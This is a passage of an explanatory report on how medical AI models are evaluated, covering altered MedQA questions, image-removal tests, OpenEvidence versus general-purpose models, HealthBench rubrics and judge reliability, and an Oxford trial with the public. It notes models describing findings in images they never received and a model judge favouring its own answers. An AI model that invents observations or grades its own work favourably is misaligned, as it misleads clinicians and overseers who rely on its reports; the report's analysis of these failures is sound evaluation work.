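| A | Oral antibiotics | Oral antibiotics | Skin biopsy | Knee replacement |
| B | Steroid cream | Steroid cream | Reassurance | Insulin |
| C | Reassurance | None of the other answers | Oral antibiotics | Reassurance |
| D | Skin biopsy | Skin biopsy | Steroid cream | Cataract surgery |
| Correct | C | C | B | C |

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the first alteration. They replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician check whether this was now correct, which it was in 68 of them. They then gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and told the models to reason step by step.

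Every model did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the paper's text and table differ on how much each lost. The size of each drop is uncertain because there were so few questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% range is about 3 to 19 points.

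Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that worked through the medicine would keep its score, so a drop suggests that it was matching familiar patterns. This assumes that the altered question is no harder. But exam questions usually ask for the best option, which a test-taker can find by comparing the four. If the answer is "none", the test-taker has to judge each of the other three unacceptable, which is a stricter test, especially in medicine, where a second-best step is often defensible. The 32 discarded questions suggest how common this is, since in many of them another option was presumably good enough to make "none" wrong.

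A model may also tend to avoid "none" even when it can work out the answer. Demir similarly found that models often picked a legal holding when "none of these" was correct. Llama's scores fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. It may have worked out only 43% of the answers and recognised the other 38% from the wording of the right option, or it may have worked out all 81% but then chosen "none" in only about half of those cases (0.43/0.81 = 0.53).

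The study did not ask the same questions without options, which would be one way to separate gaps in medical knowledge from trouble handling the options. If a model answers that the baby needs no treatment when it is given no options, but picks antibiotics when the options are three treatments and "none", its medical knowledge is fine and the problem is how it handles the options. The study also has no doctors' scores on the altered questions, which would show how much harder the alteration makes the test for people.

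The six models are also old, dating from 2024 or early 2025. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Most leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer, so they would probably lose less than GPT-4o or Llama did. But both reasoning models still lost points, and a higher score on the original questions did not guarantee a smaller drop. o3-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions but lower on the altered ones.

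### Removing or changing the image

Questions with pictures allow a more direct test, because a tester can remove information needed to answer them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with six models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. The questions came from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question includes a short description of a patient, one or more images (such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash) and a choice of answers.

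For the harder tests, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so random guessing should get 20%. The table shows accuracy before and after each alteration.

| Alteration | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 84.8% → 82.7% |
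| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 80.9% → 67.0% |
| Image removed, selected NEJM | 175 | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% → 70.9% | 67.4% → 70.3% | 61.7% → 64.0% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% | 37.7% → 31.4% |
| All wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% | 61.7% → 89.1% |
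| All wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% | 37.7% → 20.0% |
| Image swapped | 40 | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% | 76.7% → 52.5% |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA questions when the images were removed, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read medical images. The small drop is due in large part to the questions. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most JAMA items can be solved from the text, so a model can legitimately answer them without the image.

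That explanation does not work for the 175 selected questions, on which GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the image. Replacing the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions lowered its score to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. The original options must therefore have helped the model. Exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so a model might pick the diagnosis that has most in common with the others. Or the model might have recognised a question from its training data by its set of five options. Replacing the options would prevent both, so this test can't distinguish contamination from guessing based on the options.

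With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. The questions became easier because the wrong answers no longer fitted the image. Altering a question can make it much easier or much harder.

Reordering the answer options gives much weaker evidence. Without the image, reordering lowered some scores, and Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. But GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is ten of the 175 questions, and each score has a standard error of almost 4 points. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini did not change. With the image, reordering raised the scores of all three models in the table by 2 to 5 points, which is also probably due to chance.

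GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the selected questions without the image because it often declined to answer. A doctor would call this the right response to a missing X-ray, but the scoring counts it as a failure, as CLAW does with refusals to recite a statute. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's score without the image rose to 42.9%, so it evidently did not treat "Unknown" as the honest choice. The prompt asked for only an option, which encourages guessing, and a model might be more likely to say that the image is missing in an ordinary conversation. More worryingly, when asked for reasons, models sometimes described visual findings in images they had never received. The paper gives examples of this but does not report how often it happened.

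In the last test, the researchers swapped the image in 40 questions for one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on learned pairings between images and answers, but they acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to interpret. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help separate these explanations. Sticking to the old answer would suggest that a model ignored the new image, while choosing a third option would suggest that it misread the image. Even after the swap, GPT-5 was right far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, so it was using the images to a considerable extent.

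### General-purpose models and clinical tools

Exam questions were also part of a dispute over whether doctors do better with general-purpose models or with tools made for doctors. OpenEvidence offers a tool that uses the medical literature to answer doctors' questions, and estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate, a clinical reference service, sells a similar tool called Expert AI.

In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared the two tools with three general-purpose models. Dennstädt describes the three parts of the comparison in *Medicine*, an article for the German site heise online. The first used 500 MedQA questions, and the second used 500 items from HealthBench, which grades health answers against physicians' rubrics. The third used 100 anonymised questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own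 version of ChatGPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
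| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models came first in all three parts, but their leads on MedQA varied in size. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Gemini's lead of almost 8 points is too large to be chance, though contamination could account for some of it.

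Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers of the study raised contamination as a major limitation, and the researchers added the doctors' questions in response. OpenEvidence made the same objection after publication and called for a retraction. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that the team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. A few months later, OpenEvidence's Darwin got its perfect score on MedQA, and the contamination objection applies to that score too.

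It is unclear which systems contamination helps most. The specialist tools are also based on language models, which may have been trained on MedQA too. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies behind these tools do not publish which models they use or how they trained them.

The doctors' questions are better evidence because they came from real work and were less likely to be in any model's training data. The general-purpose models did better on these questions, both on average and on most individual questions. There was no statistically significant difference in safety, although reviewers often commented that OpenEvidence's answers left out clinical content, including some that mattered for safety.

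UpToDate's result is harder to interpret because it declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. If every refusal had received the lowest mark, the answers it did give would have averaged about 3.7, level with the best general-purpose model. This is the most favourable estimate for UpToDate, since reviewers may well have given refusals higher marks, for instance on safety.

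### A second comparison with the opposite result

Later in June 2026, 149 physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence with answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and preferred OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 of the questions doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week. Each physician saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, without the systems' names, and said which was better on five criteria. The general-purpose models could search the web.

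The main measure is the win difference, which is a system's wins minus its losses, divided by all its comparisons, including ties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win difference was +24.7%, Claude's was −1.5%, Gemini's −2.1% and GPT-5.5's −21.1%. OpenEvidence's largest win difference was +38.8%, for the quality of its sources. Ties were common. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they found OpenEvidence's answer more accurate 45% of the time, GPT-5.5's 15% of the time, and the two about equal 40% of the time.

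OpenEvidence supplied questions for the study, recruited the physicians and ran the survey. The researchers are not affiliated with the company, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians whom OpenEvidence emailed, 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. On questions from HealthBench, which OpenEvidence had not supplied, its lead on accuracy shrank to +14.1%. Neither favouritism among existing users nor an advantage on its own users' questions therefore fully explains the result.

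The ratings are less reliable as a measure of factual accuracy. The median physician submitted a comparison after 127 seconds, which left little time to read two answers and look anything up. Length also mattered, since every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, which probably partly explains why it ranked last.

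Physicians who saw the same pair of answers gave ratings within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, about three-quarters of the time. Two people choosing at random would do so 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs of ratings). The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, though researchers usually describe this range as only fair. Random disagreement would make a difference between systems harder to detect, so it can't have produced OpenEvidence's lead, but a shared preference for a certain length or layout could have.

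Feng and colleagues also asked the three general-purpose models to judge the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07). This is a reason to be cautious about the HealthBench part of the NYU study, which also relied on a panel of three models, although grading against a rubric leaves a judge less freedom than choosing between two answers.

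The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference explains their conflicting results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both, and it beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other, so newer general-purpose models are not the explanation. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests. The questions could also matter, since doctors may ask OpenEvidence for facts and references and take more open-ended problems to ChatGPT. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model.

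If many doctors do the same, both results could be right for the questions each study used. Feng and colleagues have published their questions and answers, so the NYU physicians could rate them with their own four-point scale. Feng and colleagues cannot yet assess the NYU team's 100 questions in turn, because the team has released only samples of them.

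## Health conversations graded against physicians' rubrics

People who ask a chatbot about their health rarely give it a list of options. A useful reply may have to explain a test result, ask for a missing fact and say whether the person should see a doctor. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to grade such replies, and 500 of the NYU team's questions come from it. HealthBench contains 5,000 simulated conversations with members of the public or clinicians, and the model answers the last message in each. According to HLTH (2025), a health technology outlet, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and its grading rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Because the conversations are simulated, the scores can't measure what real users would do with the replies.

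HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers clinicians' use of chatbots for consultations, documentation and medical research. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher who works on MedHELM calls physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

### From criteria to a score

Each conversation has its own rubric, with about ten criteria on average. According to TechRound, a technology news site, a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes a fault. A model checks the answer against each criterion. The score is the points earned minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible points.

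In an invented example, a father writes that his two-month-old daughter has a temperature of 38.6°C and asks what he can give her. The rubric awards 8 points for telling him to have her seen urgently and 5 for asking how well she is feeding. It deducts 6 for suggesting ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at that age. The model tells him to take her to hospital, doesn't ask about feeding, and suggests ibuprofen in the meantime. It earns 8 − 6 = 2 points out of 13, or 15%.

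If the judge had overlooked the ibuprofen, the same answer would have scored 8 out of 13, or 62%, so a single grading mistake can greatly change a conversation's score. Points earned elsewhere can also offset the penalty for a harmful recommendation. If the model had also asked about feeding, its answer would have scored 54% despite recommending the wrong drug. That answer would fail under Legal Research Bench's all-pass grading. The score also doesn't show whether the model lacked the rule about ibuprofen, failed to recall it, or lost track of the baby's age.

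Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria apply across many and cover general behaviour, such as referring emergencies and asking for context. OpenAI says two or more physicians validated this set. For HealthBench Professional, doctors wrote the conversations too, and physicians scored the material at several levels before OpenAI filtered it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

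### The penalty for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise its score simply by making the model write more. OpenAI now adjusts for this. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the adjusted score is

adjusted = raw − k × (L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the length of the answer in characters and k is the penalty in points. The penalty is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 became 68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500 = 64.7.

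The table shows four of OpenAI's models before and after the adjustment.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, Astra scores highest of the four models only after the adjustment for length. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra both had higher raw scores but wrote about 500 characters more per answer. Whether Astra gives better answers therefore depends on how heavily extra length should be penalized. Some penalty is reasonable, since a worried parent doesn't want to read two pages, but the formula penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding. On HealthBench Professional, Astra leads with or without the adjustment.

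### Results for models and physicians

OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot that can search peer-reviewed literature and is meant for verified US health professionals. The company also had physicians answer the same conversations, with unlimited time and internet access. The table combines the April results with scores OpenAI published in September 2026.

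| Source of the answers | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | April | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | April | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 56.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 60.9 |
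| GPT-6 Astra | September | 64.7 |

The clinicians' version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in April, 11 points above the base model. Access to medical literature is a likely reason, but The Decoder notes that nobody has separated the effect of the clinical setup from the effect of how OpenAI built the benchmark. Two newer general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, have since passed 59.0 without the clinical setup.

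Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Astra a score of 63.4, which OpenAI raised to 64.7 after finding a configuration mistake in the test. That correction is three times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, and Opus 5 answered any request that Fable 5.1 refused, so the 58.1 is a combined score for those two models.

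The rubrics cover everything a physician wanted in deliberately difficult conversations, so a score of 59 does not mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. OpenAI reports that before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that failed. This was an easier test than the rubrics because the conversations were ordinary and the doctors only had to say whether each answer was safe and accurate.

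### What the answers still miss

GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 on the consensus criteria, 58.3 on HealthBench as a whole and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Leading models therefore usually show the general behaviour that physicians agreed on, such as telling someone with alarming symptoms to seek care. Most of the points they lose must come from criteria written for a single conversation, which require particular facts, questions or advice.

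The published results only partly show which of these is the main problem. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models did worst on health data tasks, one of HealthBench's seven themes. These tasks involve interpreting clinical data such as laboratory results. Many of their criteria require the model to stay faithful to the record, for instance by not inventing a test value. Because the record already contains the right fact, breaking such a criterion is an application failure rather than a lack of knowledge.

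HealthBench also groups its criteria by the quality they measure, including accuracy, completeness and communication. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early models did well on communication and less well on accuracy and completeness. Completeness covers both facts the model left out and advice it failed to give, so a low score doesn't show which was missing. Both breakdowns are from 2025, and today's models may have different strengths and weaknesses.

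Models still sometimes fail to ask for context or to recommend care. Physicians who reviewed answers by GPT-5.5 Instant looked for failures such as missed warning signs, questions the model should have asked, and advice that didn't fit the local health system. They found fewer of these failures in its answers than in those of older models or physicians. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% over two months in spring 2026. The trend is encouraging, but without the starting rate it doesn't show how common factual errors are now.

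### Checking the judge against physicians

GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench. To check its grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and counted 186 physicians and 29,511 distinct pairs of answer and criterion. Most pairs have verdicts from two physicians.

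GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. OpenAI calculates macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". Plain accuracy would be misleading because the physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. A judge that answered "met" at random 77% of the time would have a macro F1 of 0.50. GPT-4.1's score is clearly better than that but far from the maximum of 1.

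Physicians do not agree with each other much better, with macro F1 between them ranging from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. These figures support OpenAI's conclusion, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree among themselves. MedHELM found something similar, with an intraclass correlation (an agreement score where 1 is perfect) of 0.47 for a jury of models and 0.43 between clinicians.

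The standard is not high, though, because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians giving random verdicts with a 77% pass rate would disagree on 35%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.36. The judges in DLawBench reached 0.85, but that measures agreement with the majority verdict of experts, not with a single expert.

The check's 60,896 verdicts all concern HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, so it also leaves out the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations. Some of those may be easier to grade, since a judge can look for a particular dose or test. Others may need medical judgement that the consensus criteria don't. HealthBench Professional uses a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as its judge, but GPT-4.1's results don't prove that GPT-5.4 is reliable.

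### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% and differences between physicians only 2.4%, so harsh or lenient graders are not the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in conversations where the user had left out facts or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where medicine itself had no certain answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently know how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they differ on how much a chatbot should ask or assume when the user's account is incomplete. The effect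 is large but explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, because disagreement still differs a lot between answers to the same message.

The criteria on asking for context had the highest disagreement rate, 30.0%, followed by those on emergency referrals, at 25.8%. Both behaviours are among the most important for patient safety, but scores on them are the hardest to interpret because a lost point may reflect one physician's view that another question was necessary.

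Doctors disagree in other settings too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time, but only 48% on borderline samples. In another, pathologists who read the same borderline sample twice reached the same verdict 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so we can't tell how much of the 22.5% comes from disagreement between doctors and how much from individual doctors' inconsistency.

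### How disagreement limits a score

If every case had a right verdict and each physician independently got 13% of cases wrong, two physicians would agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), close to the observed rate. A judge that made no errors would match any one physician on only 87% of verdicts, so the check would show a 13% error rate for it.

If one of these physicians graded a set of flawless answers, they would appear to meet only 87% of the criteria. A real improvement from 70% to 80% would appear as a rise from 65% to 72%. Adding more conversations would make these figures more precise but no closer to the true ones.

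Alternatively, suppose that 55% of cases are clear and physicians split evenly on the other 45%. Two physicians would again agree about 77% of the time, but nearly half the cases would have no right verdict, so no judge could match a physician more than 77.5% of the time. The highest rate at which a judge could match a physician is therefore somewhere between about 77% and 87%. The existing data cannot narrow this range because 94% of cases have only two graders. Five or ten verdicts per case would show whether physicians usually split evenly or whether one usually disagrees with the rest.

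Another physician might also have chosen different criteria for the rubric. The 22.5% covers only disagreement about whether an answer meets a given criterion. If one doctor wants the father in the earlier example to count wet nappies and another doesn't think of it, the model's score depends on which of them wrote the rubric.

In the September 2026 system card, OpenAI writes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. This fits the scores, which rose from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o3 in 2025 and then stopped rising, with a raw score of 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra. But physicians' disagreement over verdicts probably isn't enough to keep scores below 60, since much higher scores are possible even in the second scenario. Shorter answers and criteria that reflect one doctor's preferences probably contribute. The lack of progress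 since o3 is therefore weak evidence about whether models have become better at health conversations, and Astra's gain on the newer test suggests that they have.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A language model grading an answer can agree with a clinician that the answer is inadequate without identifying what is wrong with it. DeLucia and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by having GPT-5 Mini, the general-purpose Llama 3.3-70B and the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete.

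The researchers used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench and 540 answers from MedExpert, a set of questions on pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had noted what each MedExpert answer left out and how much harm the omission could do. The judges graded on a three-point scale, on a five-point scale of potential harm, or with a checklist.

DeLucia and colleagues measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Their AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, and the medical model did no better than the others. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so using the judges would have saved them almost no work.

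Even when the judge and the clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's comments were instead about its failure to say when to stop exercising or to mention conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make lifting unsafe. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the answer would have left out the warning about falling weights.

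This example also shows that a different reason can be valid, since many obstetricians would want the judge's points included. But given the errors in the other cases, the judges were probably not just more thorough. They had usually flagged something inessential when they called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not, and if they passed an answer that the clinician had failed, they had usually missed the omission.

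Two features of the study make the figures less certain. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a few hand-labelled examples. And on the HealthBench conversations, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 rather than clinicians. It compared each answer with the physicians' criteria, and the researchers called the answer complete if it met at least 75% of them. MedExpert's verdicts did come from clinicians, and the best AUC there was only 0.56, so the main finding doesn't depend on the HealthBench verdicts.

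The study provides less evidence about HealthBench's own method, in which the judge only has to check an answer against a physician's checklist. With those checklists, the three judges had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench. DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded these results as circular, since GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the reference verdicts. The results still show that different models tend to agree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. When a model wrote the checklist for MedExpert, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51.

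Together with the 60,896 verdicts, this is a reason to trust a model judge much more when a physician has decided what the answer needs. Such a judge can detect a large difference between models on the same test, such as the 28 points between GPT-4o and o3 on HealthBench, but it can't reliably rank models that are a point or two apart.

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI wrote both tests, and its own models score highest on them. The company responds that the data are public and that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations, including MedHELM. The NYU study, which OpenAI did not run, supports this, since GPT-5.2 scored highest on its HealthBench items. But anyone who reruns HealthBench still adopts OpenAI's idea of a good answer. OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 under the NYU team's rubric grading, yet physicians who compared answers to HealthBench questions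 without a rubric preferred OpenEvidence to general-purpose models. Although the two studies tested different models, the contrast suggests that rubric scores and physicians' preferences can depend on different qualities.

OpenAI also chose which conversations to include, and says it wanted a difficult test. About a third of HealthBench Professional comes from red teaming, in which doctors look for a model's weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. If OpenAI judged difficulty by how its own models performed, this selection should lower their scores more than those of competitors or physicians, so it can't easily explain their lead. The selection also makes the scores a poor guide to everyday use.

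The choice of judge is a more serious concern. GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional and was also one of the models in the April comparison. OpenAI's main defence is that GPT-4.1 matched physicians as a grader on the original test, but a judge can match physicians overall and still give higher scores to answers in its own style. This bias could account for GPT-5.4's one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7, but it is less likely to explain the 15-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians. Because the data are public, other researchers could regrade the answers with judges from several developers.

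Another weakness of the comparison with physicians is that developers can train models on what rubrics tend to reward, even though neither the models nor the physicians saw the rubrics themselves. Yang and colleagues reduced HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks to 29 general principles and trained a model by rewarding it for following them. The model did about as well as models trained on the physicians' full rubrics. A physician writing a single reply has had no such practice and may leave out points that seem too obvious to mention.

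In September 2024, physicians working alone scored lowest on HealthBench, but they improved older models' answers when they edited them, so they evidently had medical knowledge that their own replies didn't show. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians without such help.

In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses without relying on the conversations' rubrics and still rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above those written by other physicians. This is OpenAI's best reply to the concern that the models' lead comes only from the rubrics, and it makes that explanation unlikely. However, the panel judged written replies, while a doctor in a consultation can examine the patient and ask another question before giving advice.

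## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

A chatbot helps only if the patient describes the problem well enough to get a good answer and then acts on it. Tests in which physicians grade written replies leave out both steps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, included them by giving chatbots to members of the public and scoring the participants' decisions instead of the chatbots' replies.

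### The Oxford trial

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and ran the trial online between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to mention.

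Participants played the patient and chose one of five levels of care: looking after themselves at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions behind their choice. A level of care counted as correct if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and a participant needed to name only one of them.

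The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's scores in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

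| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People who used a chatbot were clearly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing a level of care. All the groups chose the right level of care more often than the 20% expected from guessing, but they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

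The scenarios may partly explain why the control group did better at identifying conditions. The first drafts of the scenarios came from British clinical guidance, and many people in the control group relied on the NHS website, which probably describes the same common conditions in similar terms. Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap between the models and the people using them. A list of conditions counted as correct if it contained one match, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model answering alone could easily list several. If each condition had an independent 34% chance of being right, a list of five would succeed 87% of the time. The scores for level of care don't have this problem because each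 person and model gave exactly one answer. The gap on those scores was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

### One haemorrhage, two answers

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the student's headache, which came from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, quotes both conversations. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other participant described the same three symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain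 haemorrhage.

The first participant didn't mention that the headache had started suddenly, which is typical of this kind of bleed. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is also a well-known warning sign of meningitis, so the description was enough to justify recommending urgent care. The reply could at least have included a question about how the headache began. A doctor would probably attribute the error more to the model than to the participant.

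GPT-4o's other reply is good evidence that it had stored the connection between these symptoms and a brain haemorrhage, but it didn't use it when the description was less dramatic. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the word "suddenly", because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently. Sending each message 50 times would have shown how much the word mattered.

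### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. One participant given the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

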